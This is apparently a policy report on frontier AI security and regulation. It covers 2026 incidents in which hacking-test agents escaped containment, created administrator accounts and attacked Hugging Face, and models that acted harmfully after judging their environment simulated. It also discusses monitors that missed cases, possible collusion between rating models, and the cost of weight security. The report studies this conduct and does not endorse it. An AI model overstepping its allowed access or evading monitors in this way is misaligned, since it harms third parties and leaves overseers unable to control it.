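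OpenAI and AISI made similar changes. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access. OpenAI puts high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls. It also expects staff who get one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule addresses the mistake of June 27, when the monitoring worked but people let the agents continue.

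A regulator could turn most of these measures into requirements fairly easily, because an inspector can ask for the record of a settings check, the written scope of a test or the monitor's log. Requiring every task to have a solution is harder to defend. Nobody knew whether ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks were possible. Cutting them would shorten the test by 22% and lose the tasks most likely to show that a new model could do something its predecessors couldn't. A better rule would let agents report that a task seems impossible and stop, which OpenAI is now training its models to do.

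The evidence for live monitoring is promising but retrospective. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. It therefore seems unwise to rely only on what a model writes about its own actions.

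### What stopped and what restarted

| Work | Stopped | Position at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal hacking tests | July 23 | Running again |
| Hacking tests of Anthropic's unreleased models by outside partners | July 23 | Running again under the new rules |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training on unreleased models | For several weeks after the incidents | Mostly running; some tasks await review or a better monitor |
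| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | July 20 | No restart announced |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models | After the incident | Largest planned run on hold; smaller runs continue |
| OpenAI's internal model behind most of the attack | July 25 | Shut down, with its weights in restricted storage |
| AISI's related tests | July 28 | No restart date announced |

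Anthropic resumed its hacking tests within six weeks, so strict rules need not end this kind of research. OpenAI had already done something similar with another model, trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access after the model misbehaved in new ways, then restored limited access with better monitoring.

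### Escaping agents and foreign spies

No spy is reported to have taken part in these incidents, and no weights are known to have left a developer, so they are much better evidence about containment than about foreign espionage. But they also give some indication of how quickly a developer would notice a thief. OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts and at one point caused an outage, yet after they got back online on July 8, they operated for eleven days before OpenAI began to stop them. A competent spy would be less conspicuous. At 1 megabyte per second, eleven days is long enough to send out nearly half of a 2-terabyte model.

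The same isolation helps against both agents and intruders. If a research cluster blocks outgoing traffic by default, neither can easily send anything out. Keeping keys outside the sandbox and watching the machines for unusual activity also help against both. Some other controls help with only one of the two, such as a written scope for agents or background checks on staff to guard against spies.

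A rule focused on weights could miss the places where these incidents began. From April, Anthropic blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those in partners' environments. Irregular's test machines presumably held no weights, so a law like California's, whose security provision covers only weights, would not have required anyone to secure them.

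Investigating an incident creates its own security problem. Wijk and colleagues read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, which is also what someone trying to copy a model would most want. OpenAI let them study the transcripts on its premises but limited how much they could publish. This seems a good compromise. METR has since agreed with Anthropic on an eight-week investigation that can be extended.

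### Should developers test less?

A good argument for limiting these tests is that Hugging Face and the other victims bore the risk without agreeing to take part, while the testers got the results. Better security may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with stronger controls. AISI admitted that it had kept giving its agents open internet access without reconsidering the risk quickly enough as models improved.

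Less testing would leave the same dangers in the models, undetected. AISI sees it as its job to find such behaviour before wider deployment. Anthropic's ordinary pre-release checks had not revealed that Mythos 5 could be this reckless, and some partners use that model without its cyber safeguards. Without tests on long, difficult hacking tasks, one of those partners might have been the first to find out.

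Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems. A test without internet access can therefore reveal a dangerous tendency, but it may not show how often that tendency would cause harm outside the test.

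It seems better to restrict how these tests are run than how many are run. Most hacking tests can run offline, and testers who want to run one online should have to show that they can stop it in time. Reporting rules also matter. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on July 23 that cites the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to report certain serious incidents that happen outside structured testing. This exemption for testing, which resembles the broad reading of the EU's research exemption, could exclude the attack that the bill cites. A narrower exemption would cover only what a model does inside the sandbox, so developers would have to file a report once the model reached anyone else's systems.

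## Estimates of what security costs research

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Pauses are easy to count, but security mostly hinders research in ways that are harder to see, such as delaying a dataset by a day or preventing a conversation between two teams.

There are at least six different costs, and most of them have a one-off part and a continuing part.

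| Cost | One-off part | Continuing part |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Shielded rooms, new chips, rebuilt networks | Guards, security staff, hired attackers |
| Slower computing | Rewriting software to suit protected chips | A loss on every run (11–13% more time per training step in one test) |
| Fewer people with access | Working out who needs what | Requests, waits and refusals |
| Less sharing of ideas | Splitting up forums and code | Repeated experiments, mistakes that nobody spots |
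| Delayed projects | Work that stops while engineers rebuild systems | Waiting periods with each new model |
| Harder hiring | Vetting the existing staff | Slower recruitment, resignations |

Small, regular losses of time add up. A researcher who spends ten minutes a day asking for access that she used to have permanently loses about 2% of her time, or one working week a year.

Money is probably the least important of the six for the largest developers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. The essay focuses more on how the rules would burden staff, and warns that proposals that ignore such burdens will lead to more inertia. It recommends that companies survey their employees about what they would accept, and offer security and safety teams support such as flexible working and counselling.

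Employees at these companies are also unusually free to leave. The same essay cites reports that about 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of $11 million each. People with that much money can afford to quit if security rules require them to work in a windowless room under escort.

On the other hand, good security might attract some people. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that other companies took more interest in a practice after candidates cited it when turning them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Candidates who admire strict security rules may also like them less when they have to work under them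 every day.

### Anthropic's spring

The best-documented case is a security drive that Anthropic began in early April 2026. Its security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos Preview was a target for well-resourced attackers, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale the old access rules did not suit, and engineers kept adding infrastructure. Anthropic therefore put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary.

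Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated from pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of data) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Other changes were permanent. Fewer accounts have standing access to weights, so some staff presumably now have to request access they used to have all the time. Researchers probably felt the default block on outgoing traffic most in the first few weeks, when ordinary jobs failed because nobody had yet approved a connection they needed. Internal services also have to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

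If the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on the drive, they put in about 29 engineer-years of work. At an assumed $1 million a year each, their wages came to $29 million, less than 0.01% of Anthropic's February valuation. The larger loss is whatever these engineers and the rotated researchers would otherwise have built, which Anthropic has not estimated.

Even with such a figure, it would be hard to tell how much of the loss security caused. Some of the engineers worked on reliability and privacy. In the same month, Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because too many were broken or rewarded cheating. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks and fixed them before using them again. That work was about alignment, but it would also have slowed down the next model.

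The drive does not seem to have done lasting damage to Anthropic's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that by November the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. This is weak evidence about the drive's effect, since Anthropic might have progressed even faster without it.

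Anthropic says it took people who built products and trained models off their usual work, but it doesn't mention moving anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities. So the temporary part of the drive may have slowed capability exploration very little, and may even have helped it by giving testers longer to study each model before the next one arrived. The permanent limits on access and outgoing traffic are more likely to affect testers, who need weights and unusual tools.

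### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI tightened its security a year earlier, in a way that probably slows research less at first and more later. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had sped up an existing clampdown after DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI put sensitive projects into compartments that staff called tents, and employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the same tent before discussing the work. It also kept much of its technology on offline computers and blocked outgoing internet connections unless someone had approved them.

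Both companies block outgoing traffic by default. The main difference is that tents restrict conversation for as long as they last, whereas most of Anthropic's engineers could go back to their old jobs after a few months. Anthropic's approach therefore seems better for capability exploration, although it does less to protect algorithmic secrets from an employee with a good memory.

Neither company has published how much research it lost to its security measures. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after the newspaper's report, so the tents did not stop it from finishing a large project, but we can't tell from that how many good ideas never reached other teams. The network restrictions also had at least one gap, an internal software service that OpenAI's agents used to get online in July 2026.

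No controlled study seems to compare how much researchers produce under different levels of security. A developer could run one fairly easily by picking half its teams at random, giving them a stricter interface to the weights for two months, and comparing how many experiments each half finished and how long each took. This would be a good measure of how much access controls slow research, but a worse measure of the effect of compartments, because closing off some teams also deprives the others of their ideas. For now, the estimates come from company announcements and models of AI progress, and the two can differ greatly.

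### Six weeks or three days?

In November 2026 Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model "very substantial" for a company in a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how soon AI could automate its own development.

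By these estimates, starting one training run six weeks late delays the point at which AI becomes dangerous by only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the initial delay.

The estimate assumes that research continues while the training run is delayed. A four-month run that starts in January instead of mid-November finishes around the end of April instead of mid-March, but it benefits from six more weeks of improvements to the data and the training recipe. The resulting model should therefore be better than the March model would have been, which makes up for most of the lost time. Researchers also keep using existing models during the delay.

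Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The model may also leave out part of what Anthropic did. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees away from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). If research slows during the delay, the later run will have less new research to make up for the lost time. Lifland favours a much longer slowdown, so a low estimate suits his argument, though the reasoning behind the estimate is plausible.

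Amodei's description can also be right. Customers and investors care when the next model arrives. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, it now makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve. But the commercial cost could be smaller than it looks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

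Anthropic wanted the six weeks to work on alignment as well as the security of its weights, so neither number measures the effect of security alone on research. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also quotes him as saying that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. That delay affected researchers more directly, since they had limited access to a model that already existed.

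### The two-week wait

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before staff may use it for research aimed at making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei suggests that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The forecasters expect two weeks to matter more than six, even though it is shorter. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model for a later milestone, superintelligence.

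| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait with every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait with every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait with every model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait with every model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

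When each new model starts helping to build its successor two weeks late, the successor also arrives a little later, and the loss grows over several generations. A single late start would have little lasting effect. The recurring loss stays moderate because staff can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates depend on AI speeding up its own development very soon. The forecasters expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown. If models help less with research than the forecasters expect, waiting two weeks for a new one will slow research less. The estimates also assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has only promised an experiment. Lifland calls his assumptions for the 60-to-90-day version generous because he applied the wait to every incremental improvement from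 January 2027.

This is one of the better delays for capability exploration because it restricts using a new model to improve other models, but not testing what the new model can do. Testers could get two weeks with the model before developers use it to work on its successor. However, the weights exist from the first day and a spy can copy them during the wait, so developers still have to guard them.

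### The less careful rival

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, thinks that only SL5 would give real assurance against theft, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful companies would be rushing ahead. Anthropic gives the same reason for not promising SL4 on its own. How soon those rivals would overtake the careful company depends on how much SL5 would slow research, which nobody has measured. A company with a three-month lead would stay ahead for two and a half years if it worked 10% more slowly than its rivals, but for only one year if it worked 25% more slowly. This difference matters a great deal because the forecasters expect the critical period to begin in 2027.

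Google DeepMind's framework, in the version Stein-Perlman quotes, described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said that they would be effective for society only if all relevant companies offered similar protection, and that Google's own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. But OpenAI would first have to judge that this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic also had an escape clause, but xAI did not.

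OpenAI's conditions seem better than Google's clause because they at least prevent a company from lowering its security to the level of the worst company's. Google's wording would let every company put off expensive security simply because the others had not started.

Still, Google had a point about society, because a developer that improves its security alone bears the full burden of doing so but achieves only a small part of the benefit. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and thieves have a 20% chance of stealing each one in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 49%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, the chance falls only to 37%, and it may fall less because thieves can concentrate on the other two. If all three cut their risk to 2%, it falls to 6%.

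If a common rule slowed every American developer by 10%, none of them would fall behind the others. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy proposal from June 2026, would require all frontier developers to secure their whole development environment against threats from inside and outside, test their defences regularly, and share details with a government agency on request. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a rule because it has already paid for some of the work. That doesn't make the rule a bad idea, but it would have to set a real minimum, because competition would still favour weaker protection if each company could choose its own level.

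Amodei wrote that he prefers rules that block the training or deployment of a new model until security catches up, because such rules encourage companies to build safer technology. Under such a rule, the developer that fixed its security first could train first, so good security would be a competitive advantage. But the rule would burden small developers more, because a shielded data centre costs them about as much as it costs large developers, and they have less money to pay for it.

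### China, and the price of a theft

No American rule binds Alibaba or DeepSeek, so they would not have to wait while American companies did. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay for the whole American industry would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead if it set research back by the full six weeks, but less than 2% if it set research back by only 2 to 3 days. A permanent slowdown is more of a concern, because a slowdown of 10% would set research back by about 36 days every year.

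Mowshowitz summarises and agrees with Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument is convincing for measures that delay research by days or weeks. It would not justify a slowdown of many years, which Lifland thinks is necessary to make AI very safe and for which he wants an agreement with China. Securing model weights is closer to the first case, and it would also slow a rival company that relies partly on copying.

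The objection also leaves out what happens if the weights are stolen. Stein-Perlman argues that if anyone can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't put safety first without risking being overtaken by the thief. Keeping a lead is a weak reason to neglect security if a spy can erase that lead in a few weeks.

We can estimate how likely a theft must be before the expected loss exceeds the delay by assuming that a theft would wipe out a lead of nine months, or about 274 days.

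| Cost of the security measure | Fall in the chance of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2.5 days (the AI Futures estimate) | About 1 percentage point |
| 36 days (a 10% slowdown for a year) | About 13 points over that year |
| 42 days (the full six weeks) | About 15 points |

These numbers double if a theft would erase only half the lead. That assumption may be more realistic, because a thief gets one model but not the staff, the chips or the plans for the next one. The measures that slow research least still look clearly worthwhile. State hackers can get into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the December assessments, so cutting the chance of theft by a few percentage points should not be difficult. The case for SL5 is less clear, since it might slow research by much more than 10%, and some of RAND's experts doubted that it would stop the most capable states.

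A developer has reason to weigh security against research speed differently than the public does. It bears most of the losses from slower research, while much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, including anyone attacked with the stolen model. Left to itself, even a well-run company will probably buy less security than the public would want. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that the US government should contribute expertise and money, which would bring the developer's incentives closer to the public's without taking away any researcher's access.

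## Proposed requirements and the room they leave for testing

A government that thinks developers spend too little on security can require more, make it a condition of federal contracts, or help developers provide it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, develops a version of each approach. It draws on eight sets of American security rules, covering chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the power grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two kinds of government contractor.

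### What works in other industries

The eight regimes share four elements, and each element has failed somewhere:

- A body with enough authority, staff and expertise. The federal office that investigates breaches of health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose substantially.
- Clear security requirements. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant.
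- Independent checks. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basics such as multifactor login.
- Penalties, or benefits that the body can withdraw. Some power companies did not fully follow voluntary standards for the grid, so Congress made it possible to penalise them in 2005.

Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regime produces the best security, because little public data exists on how well regulated companies withstand attacks. They also interviewed few current employees of AI developers. Their study is therefore good evidence about why companies fail to comply but weaker evidence about whether compliance prevents theft.

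Regulators can either prescribe a control or set a goal and let the company choose how to meet it. Suppose a university keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. Requiring a fence would make little sense there, but requiring control over who gets in would let the university lock the building. A ban on interactive coding near model weights would hold up studies of a model's internal workings. If the rule instead required that no one acting alone could copy the weights, the developer could look for a way to continue those studies. An inspector would then have to judge whether the developer's solution was good enough. It seems sensible to set fixed rules for logins and logs, and goals for research clusters.

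### Four options for AI

Under Mitch and colleagues' strictest option, Congress would pass a law turning the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now tests models by voluntary agreement, into a regulator. A developer's duties would depend on how much computation it used in training. Above 10²⁶ operations, it would have to plan its defences against nation-states, report serious breaches within 72 hours, and admit government inspectors and hackers to test its systems. Between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, it would need basic controls and a yearly audit. Below 10²³, it could certify its own compliance.

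Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would reach that cap of $400 million after 78 days, so it would have far more reason to comply than under California's $1 million maximum. The regulator could also halt the training or deployment of frontier models. Such a law should explicitly allow developers to keep testing existing models during a halt, because they still have to find out what those models can do.

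Under the second option, a developer would need authorisation before federal agencies could use its models. The required protection would range from SL1–SL3 for personnel records to SL5 for Top Secret data, and accredited private assessors would check it. This would close a gap in the present rules, which let agencies use frontier models through approved cloud services without requiring the developer to apply the full controls to the internal systems where it builds them. But a model that no agency uses, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would benefit only indirectly. And if no developer can yet reach SL5, agencies with Top Secret data could not buy from any of them.

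Mitch and colleagues also describe an industry body that certifies developers. Companies would join voluntarily but then have to accept audits and corrections. The body would list certified models in a public registry. Listing secret internal models there would reveal their existence to spies, so those models would need a confidential register.

The last option leaves companies to regulate themselves, with government help on standards, intelligence, testing and vetting. Mitch and colleagues rate this option low on security and the mandatory law high. However, the law would also place the heaviest burden on industry, while self-regulation would place none. Mitch and colleagues pay much more attention to this burden than to what researchers could still test.

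### Differential security in four steps

Under differential security, the proposal in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the trigger is that an internal model poses more risk than the developer's best public model. The essay wants frontier developers to commit to this jointly in their safety policies:

1. The company makes an inventory of its internal models, including altered versions of public ones. It might also list training data and algorithms.
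2. An automated process sorts the models and picks out those that need a full evaluation.
3. Staff assess the risk of those models. They consider what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach, and how it differs from its parent. They also ask what would happen if someone stole it, if someone tampered with it, or if the model itself acted as an insider threat.
4. The company protects the riskier models well enough to stop at least OC4 attackers, RAND's class for ordinary operations by intelligence agencies. More dangerous models get more protection.

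The assessment covers potential as well as actual risk, so staff would consider what a model could do with fewer safeguards, more training or better tools. A company could use AI to do the sorting, but the essay warns that models might collude, for instance if one rated a harmful model as harmless.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to this among existing policies, because its safeguards during development also apply to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical threshold. The safeguards don't cover models that nobody evaluates, or models that are more dangerous than the public model but not clearly Critical.

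Developers can't fully meet the OC4 minimum today because their defences are at about SL3. The essay therefore recommends that each company work out which improvements it can make now, set deadlines and publish its progress. Anthropic already has one SL4 control, allowlisting. It also limits outgoing data through its network, but SL4 requires a limit in hardware. A company could also try SL4 on a few models before extending it to the rest.

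A bigger weakness is that the proposal sets no minimum security for the public model. If a company releases a very dangerous model behind good filters, an equally dangerous internal model no longer needs special protection, even though filters don't prevent the misuse of stolen weights. Differential security should therefore supplement a fixed minimum for all dangerous weights. It also needs an outside check, since the company would otherwise decide which models count as riskier.

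### Twelve researchers and a biology model

Suppose a developer wants to know how much its best public model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff train away the model's refusals and train it further on biological data. Twelve researchers test the resulting model on an ordinary research cluster at SL3, where each of them can access the weights.

The inventory lists the new version separately from its parent model. The automated process flags it immediately, without requiring a test first, because the developer removed its refusals and added biological data.

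In the risk assessment, the biological training matters more than the missing refusals. A thief who stole the public model could train its refusals away, so stealing the helpful-only version would mainly save some work. The same thief might lack the data or expertise to repeat the biological training.

Tampering is a less obvious danger. The internal version has no customers to harm, but a spy who secretly weakened it could make the test results look reassuring, and the company might then release the public model with too few safeguards. The risk that the model itself acts as an insider threat is low if it only answers questions and can't reach the company's code or training systems. The internal version still poses more risk overall than the public model, so the company has to protect it against OC4 attackers.

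If the developer applied all of SL4 to the existing work, the researchers could no longer keep working copies of the weights or try new software freely, and some might lose access altogether. But most of the project consists of asking the model questions and grading its answers, which doesn't require a copy of the weights.

### The same tests in an isolated cluster

The developer could instead put the model in a small isolated cluster, where the twelve researchers could query but not copy it. Two custodians would manage the weights, and neither could move them alone.

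| Task | Ordinary research cluster | Isolated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model questions | From any work laptop | From a terminal connected only to the cluster |
| Run a set of test questions | Immediately | As soon as the questions have passed screening |
| Train the model on new data | Immediately | Through an interface, after screening |
| Study its internal workings | With any code | With approved tools; new code needs a review |
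| Copy the weights elsewhere | Any researcher with approval | Both custodians together |
| Show an odd answer to another team | By message | In the room, or after a reviewer releases it |

If one in 500 people is compromised, as in the earlier example of two-party approval, there is about a 2.4% chance that at least one of the twelve researchers is compromised, but only a one in 250,000 chance that both custodians are. The real improvement would be smaller, because a flaw in the cluster's software could still let someone copy the weights, but far fewer people would be able to steal them.

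The answers are harder to protect. If each researcher collects 200 answers of 1,000 words each day, the group collects about 14 megabytes a day. At that rate, moving a 2-terabyte model out would take 380 years. But in just over four days the group would have 10,000 answers, roughly the number of transcripts that Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires. Even a single page from a biology model might be dangerous. The answers should therefore stay on the cluster too, and only scores and short summaries that a second person has read should leave it.

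For this project, the isolated cluster seems clearly better than either SL3 or applying full SL4 to the old way of working. The researchers work somewhat more slowly at the start, while they bring in their questions, and whenever they need new code. The cluster would suit a study of the model's internal workings much less well, because most of that work involves new code. A rule could let a team doing such a study work inside the cluster under supervision, with its own reviewer on call.

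### Blueprints and bills

None of the proposals below is in force. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, outlines a federal law based on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Khan (2026), a critique with the same title, reviews it provision by provision. OpenAI would have CAISI evaluate frontier models before release, and large developers would pay for a yearly independent audit. But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A model that stays internal would not undergo this evaluation, although the audit might cover the controls around it.

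OpenAI wants the federal law to replace the state laws, but many of the tests, definitions and auditors that the federal law relies on do not exist yet. Khan's main worry is that Congress could cancel the state laws before they do. Developers might then no longer have to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and nothing would replace that duty for years.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan also released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, at about the same time as OpenAI's blueprint. Any such bill would have to settle the same question of timing, and also whether its duties begin when a company releases a model or when it first uses one.

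In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. A duty based on control would cover internal models as well as public ones. OpenAI cites the Hugging Face incident but does not conclude that developers should stop testing models with reduced safeguards. It wants governments to start with the safeguards most people agree on and strengthen them later. For a duty to "secure" a system to mean much, regulators would need to specify whom the system must be secured against.

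Anthropic's June framework would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, which Khan calls a sharply different answer from OpenAI's. That power would give the tests much more force, but it too applies to deployment, so it would not by itself protect a model's weights during development.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes treating the most dangerous models much like nuclear facilities. The government would audit their data centres, vet their staff for security clearance, and classify the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Models of intermediate risk would face safety evaluations, disclosure rules and state-enforced secrecy for their weights and new algorithms, while low-risk models would stay largely unregulated. Arnold relies partly on a report by Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, which described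 attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. Such attacks are a good reason to protect data centres, but they don't show that the methods for building models must become state secrets.

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | What the developer must do | Who checks | Room for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitch and colleagues, mandatory law | Computing used in training | Basic controls, plus defences against states for the largest models | Government inspectors and hackers | Fairly wide, if goals replace fixed methods |
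| Mitch and colleagues, federal authorisation | Use by a federal agency | Controls matched to the agency's data | Accredited assessors | Unaffected for models no agency uses |
| Mitch and colleagues, industry body | Joining the body | Shared controls | Outside auditors | Largely up to developers |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | More risk than the best public model | Stop OC4 attackers | The company itself | Wide in a well-designed cluster |
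| OpenAI, June blueprint | Release, for the main evaluation | Evaluations, public reports, yearly audit | CAISI and private auditors | Wide before release |
| Arnold | Dangerous capabilities | Audited data centres, secrecy, clearances | Government | Cleared staff only |

### Intelligence, vetting and government hackers

Some government help would place almost no burden on researchers. A company deciding whether to pay for SL4 needs to know whether states are trying to steal its models, and intelligence agencies are best placed to provide that information. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical details that companies can find themselves and too few assessments that executives could use.

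In an example by Mitch and colleagues, an agency learns that hackers are sending fake emails to AI companies. It removes the secret sources from its report and sends the rest to the companies, which search their systems and reply even if they find nothing. The agency combines the answers and warns the companies that were hit. This works only if the agency's reports are few and relevant, since a security team that gets too many warnings may miss an important one.

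The Cipher Brief suggests a lead agency for AI security, a centre where companies share information about threats, and voluntary guidelines for protecting internal models. The guidelines would follow those that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. That seems a good precedent, because biologists have long worked with dangerous material under precautions that depend on the risk. The Frontier Model Forum has also asked for stronger channels between government and industry.

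Government hackers could also test developers' defences. Hackers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spent about eight months on one federal agency's networks, whereas commercial tests usually last two or three months. Such a test would provide much better evidence than a policy document. But developers may not want officials inside their networks, because they want to protect trade secrets and customers' privacy and avoid closer regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the company's own security team watches every step. CISA lost some of these hackers in early 2025, so companies might have to wait for a test.

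Vetting is more intrusive. A company could send the government the names of people in sensitive jobs and get back a pass or fail for each. A similar programme for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Spies are harder to find in a database than people with such links, and mistakes would be common. If six of a company's 3,000 employees were spies, a check that caught half of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag three spies and about 30 innocent people. A fail should therefore lead to an interview rather than dismissal.

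### Money, secrecy and citizenship

Arnold responds to complaints about cost by suggesting that the government share the expense as a strategic investment. This would work best for facilities and testing that several developers can use. Subsidizing a very rich company's own security would be harder to justify.

Smaller developers have a stronger complaint. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees already report that security rules keep them out of defence work. Mitch and colleagues try to spare small developers by tying duties to computing power, but even the smallest models in their scheme would have to meet basic standards, which they suggest could resemble SL3. Taken literally, this would require a university with a tiny model to defend it against criminal gangs. A better rule would exempt models that are no more dangerous than those anyone can download, as the EU's Code of Practice does.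 Khan points out that audits and evaluations could still burden a start-up just as it reaches the frontier. Free government security tests, which defence contractors can already get, would reduce that burden.

State control would let officials decide who may work on a model and what researchers may publish about it, and they can also use those powers against a company they dislike or to hide a danger that embarrasses them. The June 2026 export order showed how quickly one official could cut off a company's staff. Although Arnold has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, he thinks the threat from China justifies it here. But a tester who finds that a model can help make a weapon may have to warn hospitals, other developers and foreign governments, and classification would make that slow or illegal.

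Limits on a regulator's power would help more than relying on its good intentions. Mitch and colleagues would give major decisions to a board of five, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, though such appointees are not very independent of the president. Khan stresses public consultation and a reasoned basis for every new binding rule. Secrecy rules should also be limited to weights and specific methods, so that they don't cover the finding that a model is dangerous.

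Requiring formal security clearances would hurt foreign researchers most, because only American citizens can get them. If four of the twelve biology researchers were foreign nationals, the project would lose a third of its staff. Mitch and colleagues describe an alternative in which the government checks people for links to foreign intelligence without granting a clearance. These checks could include foreign nationals, but they would need new legal authority, and the agency that runs background checks has a large backlog. For most testers, an isolated cluster is probably better than exclusion, because it limits what any one of them can take, regardless of nationality.

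### Overseers can leak too

Every report, audit and outside test increases the number of people who know something worth stealing. If 50 outsiders learn about an internal model and one in 500 people is compromised, the chance that at least one of the 50 is compromised is 9.5%. For a visiting team of three, it is 0.6%. The outsiders usually learn much less than the developer's own staff, so these figures do not measure the chance of losing the model.

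Under Mitch and colleagues' mandatory law, large developers would send the government their security plans, vulnerability scans and quarterly risk reports. The regulator's files would be a more attractive target than any one auditor's notes, because a single break-in at the agency could reveal the weaknesses of every frontier developer. Hackers have broken into federal agencies before.

Redaction reduces the risk but lets the company hide embarrassing facts. OpenAI's June blueprint would let developers choose what to redact. Khan doubts that a yearly audit would correct this, because the auditor would check only whether the company follows its own framework. She wants the developer to file the full version confidentially with a regulator, and someone independent to settle disputes over redactions.

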